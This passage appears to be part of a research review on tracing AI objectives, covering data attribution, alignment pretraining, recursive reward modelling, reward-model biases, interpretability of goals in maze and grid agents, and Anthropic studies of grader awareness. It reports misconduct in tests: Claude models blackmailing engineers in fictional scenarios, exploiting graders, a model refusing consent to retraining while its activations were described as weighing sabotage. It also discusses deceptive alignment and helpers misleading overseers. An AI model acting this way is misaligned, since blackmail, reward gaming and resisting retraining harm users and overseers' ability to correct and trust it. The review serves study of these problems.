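Filtering often fails for broader traits. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned OLMo 3 on 25,000 examples and studied seven habits the model picked up, including presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples with several attribution methods, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained. For every habit except refusing harmful requests, this generally worked no better than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples mentioned feelings or concerns being valid, but removing the top 10% did not make the model say this less often.

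Both methods did better than random removal on a mixture of 6,000 harmful and 6,000 harmless examples. Removing the half that a language model judged worst eliminated emergent misalignment, which had been at 18.7%. Using influence functions to choose what to remove left it at 12.2%, and random removal left it at 13.9%. This mixture was easier for the language model to sort than Paulo and colleagues' data would have been, because every example in their data was bad advice.

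Rosser and Lee also fine-tuned a model only on coding problems, and it still leaned liberal and presented both sides. Their best guess is that the model already contained an assistant character with these habits before fine-tuning, and that almost any fine-tuning on assistant-style answers elicits it. If so, the fine-tuning examples trigger habits that the model learned earlier in training.

A trait can also be spread thinly over a whole dataset. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, predicted from the data alone how DPO would change the model's ranking of values, with a rank correlation of 0.74. *where do llm values come from* reports that a random 1% of a dataset gives similar predictions to the full dataset. However, many of the values change together with the model's general tendency to refuse, so part of the predictions' accuracy may come from predicting that one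 trait.

### Changing what models read about AI

To find out whether values come from pretraining, researchers have to pretrain models on different data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this with four models of 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus about 1% generated documents, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other. They then asked each model to choose between two actions for an AI assistant. The "article" questions covered situations that also appeared in the generated documents, while the "textbook" questions did not.

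| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents on misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents on aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Because the researchers controlled the data, this is much stronger evidence of cause than an influence score. The effect of the good examples also lasted. After identical further training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The effect of the bad examples was less predictable, since the model trained on them ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that all four models still showed emergent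 misalignment after narrow fine-tuning.

The timing of the data can matter as much as their content. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, added short first-person reflections on values to about 10% of a 3-billion-parameter model's training documents. When the reflections appeared throughout pretraining, the model ranked truthfulness and justice highest. When the same reflections appeared only in the last stage, it ranked learning and creativity highest, as did models trained without them. Tice and colleagues, by contrast, got most of their benefit from the final 10% of training, so late data can change some behaviour even if they do not change how a model ranks values. The standard influence formula does not account for the order of the examples, so it cannot represent these differences.

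Anthropic used retraining to investigate why its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three explanations. Safety training might have encouraged the behaviour by mistake, other training might have generalised badly, or safety training might have left a gap that the model filled with what it had learned in pretraining about how AI systems behave. The paper favours the third. Further training on generated documents about Claude's intended character and on stories about admirable AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Misalignment also fell during reinforcement learning, which counts against the first two explanations.

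In a public statement quoted by Gulf News, Anthropic said it believed the behaviour originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil. The experiment doesn't establish this, since good stories could suppress the behaviour whatever had caused it. A direct test would be to pretrain a model again without the text about evil AI. Tice and colleagues' filtered model comes closest to this, and it still chose the misaligned action in 31% of the article questions.

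### Attribution through reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the training examples are the system's own actions. Removing one changes the next update to the policy, and the changed policy then generates different examples. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that asking what would have happened without an example can therefore mean two things. An investigator could remove the example and keep the later data as they were, or remove it and let the system gather new data.

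*A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) avoids the problem by scoring examples within a single round of training. But Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *RL-IF* that short-term and long-term influence can have opposite signs. In a spacecraft-landing game, some examples that seemed harmful within one round were beneficial over many. Their method follows the effect of removing an example through every later update. For two simulated robots, its scores had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real effects of removing data, even over just two rounds.

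Models learn reward hacking through reinforcement learning. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) described the use of influence functions to select data for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as an open question. Tracing a model's reward hacking to particular episodes is therefore much harder than tracing bad advice to a fine-tuning set.

### From the source of a behaviour to its aim

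Even a perfect attribution of a behaviour to training data may not identify the objective behind it, because several objectives may produce the same behaviour. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A model had to choose which of five ships to send on a trading voyage. Before learning the task, one copy trained on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and another trained on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. Both copies then trained on the same 8,192 examples, in which following the charter and maximising profit always meant choosing the same ship. When the two later required different choices, the first copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time.

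The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit over the charter. The first copy now followed the charter only 13% of the time, but in conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as before. An investigator who relied on the 190 million tokens, or on the model's statements about itself, would have got its objective wrong.

*where do llm values come from* raises a related objection to ranking training examples at all. For every behaviour, some example promotes it most and another opposes it most. After DPO, OLMo 3 began to validate the delusions of a user with psychosis. The top-ranked training pair favoured compliance and the bottom-ranked pair favoured refusal, but the ranking could not explain why the model learned to comply rather than refuse.

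If f measures how often the model picks the right ship in the ambiguous cases, examples that teach either motive will score highly. To trace one motive, an investigator needs an f that measures behavior in cases where the two motives lead to different choices. Testing the model on those cases already shows which motive it follows in them. Attribution can then help a developer find the data to change.

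## Does recursive reward modelling reveal the objective?

Attribution starts from a finished network. Developers could instead set up training so that the objective is in a separate model that they can examine. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed using a reward model for this. As in the standard method for language models, developers train the reward model on people's judgements and train the agent on the reward model's scores.

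These steps run at the same time, so people can correct the reward model when the agent finds a flaw in it. In an Atari experiment that Leike and colleagues reproduce, researchers instead froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent on it. The agent's score from the reward model kept rising while its true game score collapsed.

The proposal assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. For example, finding a round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once can take a very long time, but checking a proposed trip is quick.

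### The recursion

Some results are too hard for people to judge unaided. Leike and colleagues give the example of training an agent to write a fantasy novel. Training needs many judgements, and a person would have to read a whole book to make each one. They therefore suggest that agents trained on easier tasks should help with the judging.

1. People train agent A₁ on tasks they can judge alone, such as checking grammar or summarising a chapter.
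2. A₁ helps people to judge the work of A₂, which describes how the plot and characters develop over a whole book. These judgements train a reward model, and its scores train A₂.
3. A₂ helps people to judge the novels of A₃. These judgements train another reward model, and its scores train A₃.

This is recursive reward modelling, in which people do a smaller share of the evaluation at each level and rely more on agents they already trust. The helpers must together assess every aspect of the novel that matters, because the writer may do anything with an aspect that nobody assesses. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose how to divide up the evaluation and another look for omissions.

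### The reward model and the policy

Leike and colleagues claim that if we understand the reward function, we know what the agent is optimising for. A reward model is useful to an investigator because it is an explicit object. Developers can give it any input, including behaviour the agent has never shown, and compare its scores with people's judgements. In nine Atari games, learned rewards followed the true score closely in some, such as Beamrider, and poorly in others, such as Breakout. Helpers can also point out flaws that a person would miss, such as a contradiction between two distant chapters of a book.

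But the reward model contains only the training objective, and the policy may have learned a different one, as the CoinRun agent did.

Leike and colleagues recognise part of this problem, which they call the reward-result gap. It is the difference between the reward model and the reward that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from the agent's policy. They attribute it to causes such as too little exploration, rewards that are too rare, and changes in the agent's surroundings. A deceptively aligned system would not show this gap during training.

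*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) therefore pairs recursive reward modelling with relaxed adversarial training. In ordinary adversarial training, developers search for inputs on which a model fails and train it on them. In the relaxed version, a person assisted by a model estimates how likely the system is to behave deceptively or catastrophically, and training lowers that estimate while raising reward. The estimate covers both the policy and the reward model. Leike and colleagues mention feedback on an agent's internal reasoning as an option, but their basic scheme uses feedback only on outcomes.

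Hubinger thinks that whether the system adopts its training objective depends mostly on how well this addition works. Reward modelling might produce deceptive systems more readily than imitation training does, but it might also produce helpers that are better at examining other networks. It could also rule out one safeguard Hubinger considers, verifying that a system looks no further than its current step and so has no reason to deceive anyone. A system that plans for reward over a whole episode would fail that check. Developers would instead have to verify that it doesn't plan beyond the episode, which may be harder.

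Training against the estimate is also risky, because a system can lower it either by becoming safer or by getting better at misleading the person who makes it. Hubinger leaves open whether the reward would be right, since the judgements at every level come partly from models that may have their own aims.

### Interpreting reward models

An objective may be simpler than the behaviour it produces, which is one reason to study reward models. A passenger in a strange city can't predict each turn the driver will take, but can predict that they will arrive at the airport. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) uses this example, taken from earlier work, to argue for interpreting the reward model as well as the policy.

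Researchers trained reward models on the true rewards of small grid worlds and Atari games, a task that should be easier than learning from human judgements. They measured how much each part of the picture affected the predicted reward, formed a hypothesis, and tested it on pictures they made by hand.

In one grid world, a goal block appeared in one of two corners, and covering it earned a reward of 1. The learned reward model seemed to give 1 whenever no goal block was visible after a move, presumably because an agent standing on the block hides it. When the researchers removed the block, the model gave a reward close to 1 although the agent had reached nothing. When they showed it two blocks, one covered by the agent, it gave a reward close to 0.

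In a world with two goals, agents trained on the reward model did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward, despite this seemingly serious error. The model gave them a reward of about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less for being anywhere else, so reaching a goal was still their best option. Michaud and colleagues point out that the same reward model would fail badly in a world with an object that destroyed every goal block, because it would reward the agent for going to that object. An investigator can therefore understand how a reward model computes its scores and still not know what an agent trained on it will do.

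The Atari results were similar. In Seaquest, the reward model relied on the score display. In Breakout, where the display updates one step too late to be useful, it followed the ball. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) proposes replacing a learned reward with a simpler equivalent before studying it.

A reward model for language accepts too many inputs to test them all, but researchers can test every possible one-token answer to a question. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) did this for ten leading reward models, with questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Meta's Llama scored words about individual achievement and freedom higher than those built on Google's Gemma did, and the Gemma models scored words about love and relationships higher. The language models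 they were built on differed in the same way. The difference also appeared when the researchers trained their own reward models on identical data. A reward model can therefore contain preferences that did not come from the people whose judgements trained it.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for known and suspected biases, then tried a simple repair. To correct for length bias, they found the direction in the model's internal activity that separates long answers from short ones, and removed the component along that direction before the model computed its score.

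| Bias | What the tests found | Did the simple repair help? |
|---|---|---|
| Length | An older model favoured long answers; several newer ones penalised them, even when the long answer was right and the short one wrong | Yes |
| Expressions of doubt | Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer came with a statement of uncertainty | Yes |
| Position | All five models favoured answers in some positions of a list | For three models |
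| Agreement with the user | On questions they could otherwise answer, models favoured the user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time | Not without trade-offs, such as less agreement with users who were right |
| Writing style | Scores had a weak correlation with how typical a text was of particular language models | Fein and colleagues class it as resistant |

The newer models' bias against length probably arose from attempts to remove a bias towards it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports a similarly superficial preference in reward models and language models used as judges, which had an 89.5% preference for structured answers.

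These tests need an investigator who already suspects a bias. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a language model to explain why a reward model scores one answer above another. The paper tested each explanation by rewriting both answers. For example, if the winning answer scored higher because it sounds more formal, making it less formal should lower its score, and making the losing answer more formal should raise that answer's score.

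Even after training on the results of such tests, the explanations passed in both directions only 38% to 48% of the time. Yet they predicted which answer the reward model preferred in 82% to 92% of cases, so an explanation can evidently predict a score without identifying what caused it.

The method was still useful for finding faults. In one reward model, it found six possible routes to reward hacking, including padding, repeating the user's details back to them, and adding precise-looking ranges of uncertainty. Retraining the model on examples written so that the worse answer had one of these features raised its accuracy on a test of reward hacking from 70.2% to 78.7%. Retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%.

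A bias in a reward model only suggests a hypothesis to test about the policy trained with it, because the policy may not have learned to exploit that bias. Researchers have since trained a model to exploit reward model errors, to see whether auditors could discover that it was doing so.

### Does assistance improve people's judgement?

The recursion works only if people judge better with help. In an early test at OpenAI, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise short sections of novels and then to summarise the summaries (*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*). People could judge each step quickly without having read the book. The final summaries were sensible, but they matched the quality of human ones for only about 5% of books.

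Researchers then turned to critiques written by models. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists self-critique, from 2022, among the proposed ways for a weaker system to supervise a stronger one. OpenAI's CriticGPT, from 2024, did better than individual people, but according to *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people working with it did no better than it did alone.

If critiques are also hard to judge, people could judge critiques of critiques. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this with exam questions in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. When people wrote all the answers and critiques, their accuracy on a mathematics test was 66% when they answered directly, 83% when they compared two answers, 91% when they compared two critiques, and 94% when they compared two critiques of critiques. Spending the same total effort on direct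 answers and taking a majority vote gave 86%, so the gain did not come from effort alone.

The gains stopped sooner when an AI model wrote the material. On harder mathematics questions, people scored 44% alone, 69% when they judged the model's answers and 70% when they judged its critiques, but 66% at the next level. The tests were small, so this drop could be chance. Still, they provide no evidence that adding levels keeps helping once a model writes the critiques.

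Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a more realistic task, checking the facts in 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, while individual people were right 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, its accuracy was only 60.5%, while a majority vote of people reached 71.3%. Using the people's vote for those sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

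The researchers then helped people with the difficult sentences. Showing them the AI's search results and quoted evidence raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. Also showing them the AI's reasoning and verdict helped when the AI was right but made mistakes more likely when it was wrong, so there was no significant gain overall.

After more practice, people had improved so much at working alone that the evidence no longer helped. Seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than having no help.

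This agrees with a meta-analysis of 106 studies, cited in *READY or Not* (2026), in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Assistance can help, depending on the task, the person and what the assistant shows them. These experiments measured how accurately people judged answers or summaries, but none checked what objective a policy would learn from those judgements.

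Recursive reward modelling seems to be little used outside experiments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using this kind of oversight method in production. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* says it is too early to rank recursive reward modelling against its main alternatives.

### Errors that pass from level to level

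Leike and colleagues hoped to argue by induction that the whole chain is safe. If A₁ is aligned, and an aligned helper always leads to an aligned successor, then every later agent is aligned too. The argument fails if small errors grow from one level to the next, and Leike and colleagues left open whether this would happen. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) model a chain of oversight in which every level must succeed, so the probabilities multiply. If each of five levels succeeds 90% of the time, for example, the whole chain succeeds 59% of the time.

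Designers could try to make the chain correct itself, for instance by using several helpers or training some to look for others' mistakes. This works only if the helpers make different mistakes. The gains in the fact-checking study depended on people's errors differing from the AI's. In recursive reward modelling, the helpers and the policy may be copies of one network, as Leike and colleagues suggest for practical reasons. Even separate networks may share a base model and inherit its preferences, as Christian and colleagues found for reward models. Helpers are unlikely to report a flaw they share with the policy. If that flaw is an objective they have reason to hide, they may also mislead people on purpose.

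Recursive reward modelling is a way to train systems and judge their work, and it inspects a learned objective only indirectly. Leike and colleagues suggest that helper agents could interpret the next agent's internals for the person judging it. This would inspect the objective directly, but it would need a reliable method for finding an objective inside a network, which the recursion does not provide.

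## Can a goal be found inside the network?

A trained network contains two kinds of numbers. Its parameters stay fixed once training ends. Its activations are the values it computes from each input, layer by layer, to produce an output. If the network has a goal in the mechanistic sense, some pattern in these numbers should correspond to it, and changing the pattern should change what the network does.

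### Tools for reading and changing activations

Some white-box tools only read a network's activations. They can show that a pattern correlates with something, but not that the network uses it. Other tools change the activations, which can show that a pattern affects the network's output.

- A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations that investigators fit to predict some property, such as whether a maze's exit is to the left. If it predicts well on new inputs, the activations contain that information. This is a correlation. A simpler version takes the difference in activations between two matched prompts, only one of which involves a concept, and measures how closely other activations align with that difference.
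- In activation patching, investigators run the network on two inputs and copy some activations from one run into the other. If the output changes, those activations help to cause it.
- A steering vector is a pattern, often the difference between activations on two contrasting inputs, that investigators add or subtract while the network runs. A resulting change in behaviour is causal evidence. A strong enough push in any direction can disrupt a network, however, so the experiment needs a control vector with an irrelevant meaning.
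- A sparse autoencoder, the tool used in *IR³* to take a reward apart, splits activations into features from a dictionary. Investigators need not choose a concept in advance, but they have to work out what each feature means from the inputs that activate it. A feature's activity is a correlation, and removing or amplifying the feature tests for causation.
- Some tools turn activations into text. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and Anthropic used such oracles in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. A natural-language autoencoder produces a short description of an activation. Both give correlations at best, and the text may be wrong.

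### A network that looked for cheese

The researchers who trained the CoinRun agent also trained networks to find a piece of cheese in a maze. One network was trained only on mazes with the cheese somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese could be anywhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies this network, which has 3.5 million parameters and takes an image of the maze as input.

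They first tested whether the agent's choices were predictable. In more than 5,000 mazes, the routes to the cheese and to the corner separated at a point they called the decision square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A simple statistical model was right 82.4% of the time. It used the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, along with the straight-line distance and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese.

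The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict whether the agent would go to it, even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps. If only the length of the path mattered, the straight-line distance would make no difference, so seeing cheese nearby seems to make the agent pursue it. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the context determines which one it pursues. A single objective in which cheese counts for less the further away it is could also describe this behaviour.

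About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, called channels. Positions in a channel correspond to positions in the maze, so the researchers could view each channel as a picture. In 11 of them, high values appeared where the cheese was and moved when the cheese moved.

To test whether the network used these 11 channels, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with those from other mazes. The agent's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the agent mainly through the cheese's location, but they must also carry something else, because the move sometimes changed even when the location was the same.

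The researchers then set one of the 32,768 activations, at a single position in channel 55, to +5.5. The agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze corresponding to that position. It still had to find its way around the walls, so the change gave it a destination rather than a fixed series of moves.

This redirection was only partial. Mini and colleagues measured it by taking the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the direct path to a target square, so that a long path would not score lower just for being long. Two moves with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, for example, score √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average over all squares was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Putting real cheese in the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese. The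 agent was hardest to steer to squares far from the path to the top-right corner.

Steering vectors gave some evidence that the agent has separate mechanisms for seeking the cheese and the top-right corner. The researchers made a cheese vector by taking the network's activations in a maze with cheese and subtracting those in the same maze without it. Subtracting this vector while the agent ran made it much less likely to turn towards the cheese, though adding the vector had no effect. They made a corner vector by comparing activations in mazes whose top-right ends were at different heights. Adding this vector drew the agent towards the corner, while subtracting it had no effect. Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the corner vector at the same time produced both effects. These results favour describing the agent as having two goals rather than a single objective.

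It is less clear that the 11 channels contain a goal. They contain the location of the cheese, which the agent often seeks, but an agent that avoided cheese would also need that information. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network, and the edit to channel 55 resembles showing it cheese that isn't there. Both edits may change the network's representation of the maze without changing its goal. The goal would then lie in how later layers use the channels, which these experiments reveal only through the agent's moves. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of separating goals from mistakes can therefore reappear inside the network.

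### Plans and maps

A network can represent where something is without planning how to reach it. Planning matters a great deal in the puzzle game Sokoban, because the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and cannot pull them back, so one careless push can make a level impossible. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* cites *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* as evidence of learned planning. In the Sokoban study, researchers trained linear probes to predict an agent's future moves, then used the probes to alter its internal state, which changed its later moves. The agent also solved more levels when it had extra steps of computation before its first move. In difficult positions, it sometimes gained extra steps by pacing in circles.

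Nobody had built planning into this agent, so training can evidently produce it. This brings the agent closer to what Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser, a system that searches for plans that score high on an internal objective. But the probes detect the planned moves, not the objective the network uses to choose between plans.

The paper that cites this work reports its own experiments on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The model was given a text grid of walls and open squares, along with its own position and a goal, and chose one move at a time. Reflecting or rotating the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change its performance. This suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to accidental features of the layout.

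The model sometimes picked up keys it didn't need. When a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two routes to the goal were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time. The researchers suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. An investigator who saw only these runs might conclude that the model's objective was to collect keys, although it had been instructed only to reach the goal.

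The researchers then tried to decode what the model represented about the grid. They recorded activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason, and trained probes to identify the contents of each square. On 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe was right 39.1% of the time and a small neural network was right 75.7% of the time, though a more powerful probe may compute part of the answer itself instead of reading it directly from the activations. The decoded maps placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but often missed walls.

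For each move, the researchers also calculated what would have been best if the decoded map were accurate. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the decoded map. A behavioural test would count these moves as failures to pursue the goal, but they may be competent attempts to reach a goal whose location the model had wrong.

Some of these matches must be coincidence, since there are only four possible moves and more than one is often right. The real grid also accounted for the model's choices slightly better overall, with about 87% of all moves right on the real grid and 82.5% on the decoded map. Allowing several possible positions for the agent and the goal raised the map's figure above the real grid's, but it also makes more moves count as right. The maps probably explain some of the errors, but the 57.9% figure overstates how many.

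The model's activations also contained some information about its future moves. Before the model reasoned, a probe predicted its next move correctly 41.5% of the time and its next five moves 7.3% of the time, while guessing would get all five right about 0.1% of the time. After the model reasoned, accuracy on the next move rose to 66.5%, but the map and plans of five moves or more became harder to decode. An investigator looking for a long-term plan in this model would therefore do better to look before it reasons than just before it acts.

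### Represented but not pursued

The grid-world researchers also tested whether patching could change the model's moves. They chose pairs of seven-by-seven grids with the agent or the goal in a different place, so that the correct move differed, and copied the model's activations on one grid into its run on the other. Patching a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts, even in layers from which they had decoded the map. Patching every layer at once always changed it.

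The model may have used the goal's position even in the failed cases. The information could be spread over many layers, with the rest making up for a change in one. The successes reveal little about where in the network the goal is represented, because copying every layer's activations for the whole grid is almost the same as giving the model the other grid. The experiment does show that even if something can be read from a layer, changing that layer may not change what the model does.

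A model must also represent many goals it does not have. To write a convincing villain, it has to represent what the villain wants, and to review code for cheating, it has to represent cheating. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two releases of one underlying model, gives an example. In a test conversation, an investigator asked the model whether it would consent to retraining. It calmly refused consent but said it would not sabotage anything. A natural-language autoencoder described the model's activations on those same words as "weighing sabotage to avoid its own dissolution of awareness". Anthropic cautions that because the conversation was about the model's autonomy, the autoencoder may have picked up associations that the model had not adopted. The model showed no serious resistance in this or other tests.

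Intervening on the network can help distinguish a goal the model pursues from one it only represents, such as a villain's aim in a story it is writing. If researchers weaken the representation of a goal the model pursues, the model should do less to bring that goal about, even in situations that call for quite different actions. Weakening the representation of the villain's aim should make the story worse without changing the model's own behavior.

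Steering can change a model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to the representation being steered. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes steering that model against its representations of being tested. Misaligned behaviour increased, as one would expect if the model behaved better when it suspected a test. But it also increased, though by less, under most of the control vectors, which came from contrasts such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Only the difference between the two effects is evidence that suspecting a test changes the model's behaviour, and even this is uncertain because the steering lowered the quality of the model's output.

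### Finding planted objectives

The evidence is easier to judge when investigators already know the model's objective. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) planted objectives in two models and tried to find and suppress them.

Their method relies on language models having much in common. They trained one dictionary of 65,536 features, which they call an atlas, on the activations of four models. They then described a fifth model's activations as accurately as they could using those features. Whatever the description missed was specific to the fifth model, at least compared with the other four. They trained a smaller sparse autoencoder on this remainder, where a planted objective should compete with fewer ordinary features of language.

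Wu and Che used small sets of additional weights to plant three objectives, one at a time, in a Mistral model and a Qwen model. The objectives were promoting a fictional dessert brand called Lunaria Mousse, defending Ptolemy's ancient theory of planetary motion, and bringing up the Flying Spaghetti Monster, the deity of a parody religion. Wu and Che then ranked features by how much more active they were in answers that displayed the objective than in control answers. A feature matching the planted objective ranked first in every run. When an ordinary sparse autoencoder was used instead, the best matching feature in the Mistral models ranked 12th on average, and with a method that compares two models, it ranked 9th.

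Wu and Che then subtracted the six most relevant features while the models wrote their answers. The share of answers that expressed the objective fell from 1.000 to 0.588 at a strength of 14, 0.050 at 15 and 0.000 at 16. Subtracting the features only while the models read the prompt had no effect, even at a strength of 64, so the planted behaviour depends on what happens while the model writes its answer. Wu and Che acknowledge that suppression can make answers generic.

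This is a striking result for a planted behaviour, but a test based on brand promotion may detect a topic more than a goal. The texts that most activated the leading features included "signature mousse cakes". A feature for the topic of mousse would also respond to that phrase, and suppressing it could stop the promotion by leaving the model unable to write about mousse. The controls do not rule this out, because the models never expressed the objective on those prompts even before suppression. A better control would be a neutral question about Lunaria Mousse, which a model should still be able to answer if suppression had removed only its tendency to promote the brand.

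A goal should also show up in more than one kind of action. A model that wanted the brand to succeed might criticise a rival, order the mousse when booking a caterer, or recommend the mousse without naming it. If suppressing the same features stopped all of these actions, that would be much better evidence of a goal. If it stopped only the sentences that mention mousse, the features would more likely represent a way of talking than a goal.

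The method also requires answers in which the model already displays the objective, so an auditor has to know or guess which prompts will produce them. The method could miss an objective that all the models shared, because it would look normal in the atlas. That matters if common training methods tend to produce the same unwanted objective in every model.

Wu and Che also found a pattern in Qwen that they had not planted. Its remainder contained features concerning emergency powers, suspended media, and law and order. On one set of prompts about social issues, Qwen always favoured law and order over individual rights. With the features suppressed, it did so in 42% of its answers, and its answers to 100 control questions about subjects such as mathematics and cooking were unaffected. A consistent slant like this could equally come from a political aim or from a habit of phrasing learned from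 the training data.

### Graders inside Claude

Nobody has planted an objective for investigators to find in the models that people use every day. Anthropic has looked for signs that these models seek the grader's approval, an objective that training might plausibly produce.

A study of Claude Opus 4.8 sampled tens of thousands of episodes from reinforcement learning. In each episode, it took the activations at 50 random tokens of the model's output and used a natural-language autoencoder to turn them into text. A Claude model then judged whether each description concerned a grader or a marking scheme. About 5% of episodes showed signs of grader awareness even though the prompt had not mentioned grading and the model had not written about it.

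In 0.5% of all episodes, including those whose prompts mentioned grading, the awareness seemed exploitative, meaning that the model adapted its behaviour to game the grader rather than do the task as intended. Anthropic calls the findings preliminary and does not trust the method to give precise rates. The 5% figure could be too low, since the method looked at only a few tokens per episode. It is also an average over training, so it may not describe the finished model.

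A model can also know about a grader without working for its approval. This model was being graded, so a belief that it was would be correct. A student who knows that an essay will be marked may still care about the subject.

Anthropic investigated this further in coding tasks for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, though it used a version of the model that differs in important ways from the released one. It compared training environments with a high and a low risk of grader hacking, in which the model exploits a grader that is itself an AI model. Using the natural-language autoencoder, it found more grader awareness in the high-risk environments, and signs of exploitation almost only there. Most of the time, the model seemed only to believe that a grader existed.

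Because these descriptions can be hallucinations, Anthropic checked them with probes. Each probe was the difference between the activations at the end of "The Assistant is writing code:" and those at the end of a longer version, such as one stating that a language model would grade the code's style. Activations from the high-risk environments aligned more closely with the probes than those from the low-risk ones. Within the high-risk group, the alignment was closer in episodes that the autoencoder had flagged. Sparse autoencoders failed to measure grader awareness. Anthropic suspects that their dictionaries lacked a feature for such a complex idea, or that its own method of interpreting features was inadequate.

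Grader awareness in the high-risk environments increased over training. A monitor that checked the model's written reasoning for references to non-existent instructions also flagged more episodes as training went on, but far fewer than the autoencoder did. Reading only the written reasoning of these models would therefore miss most of the apparent awareness.

These results are correlational, and both tools could be responding to other differences between high-risk and low-risk tasks. Anthropic therefore steered the model against grader awareness in a sample of the high-risk environments, at a strength low enough to do negligible damage to its output. All three habits it measured became less common: presenting minor decisions as judgement calls, drawing attention to its own good conduct, and declaring that it had followed the user's instructions. The model's reward for behaviour also fell,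 and fell most with the vector aimed most specifically at exploiting a grader.

The descriptions and probes are evidence that the model represents its grader, and the steering is evidence that it acts on that representation. Reward-seeking, in the broad sense used in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), requires both. But steering affected how the model presented its work much more than how it solved the problem, so the experiment gives little reason to think that approval was its overriding aim.

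Grader awareness does not fully explain even these three habits. Anthropic found little grader awareness in real coding sessions inside the company. When it rewrote training prompts to look more like those sessions, the habits became less common and the reward fell, but measured grader awareness fell only modestly. Something else in the prompts must also have been encouraging the habits. Anthropic did not run the opposite experiment, which would steer a model towards grader awareness to see whether it cheated more. It describes that experiment as the direct way to test whether grader awareness makes a model more inclined to exploit its tasks.

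## Is the model pursuing the task or the grader?

Anthropic's steering experiment altered a model's representation of its grader. Investigators can also alter what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes to match. They need to intervene in some way because a model that pursues the task and a model that pursues the grader's approval act alike as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. For example, if developers want honest answers and their grader scores honesty accurately, both models will be honest, however varied the training tasks are.

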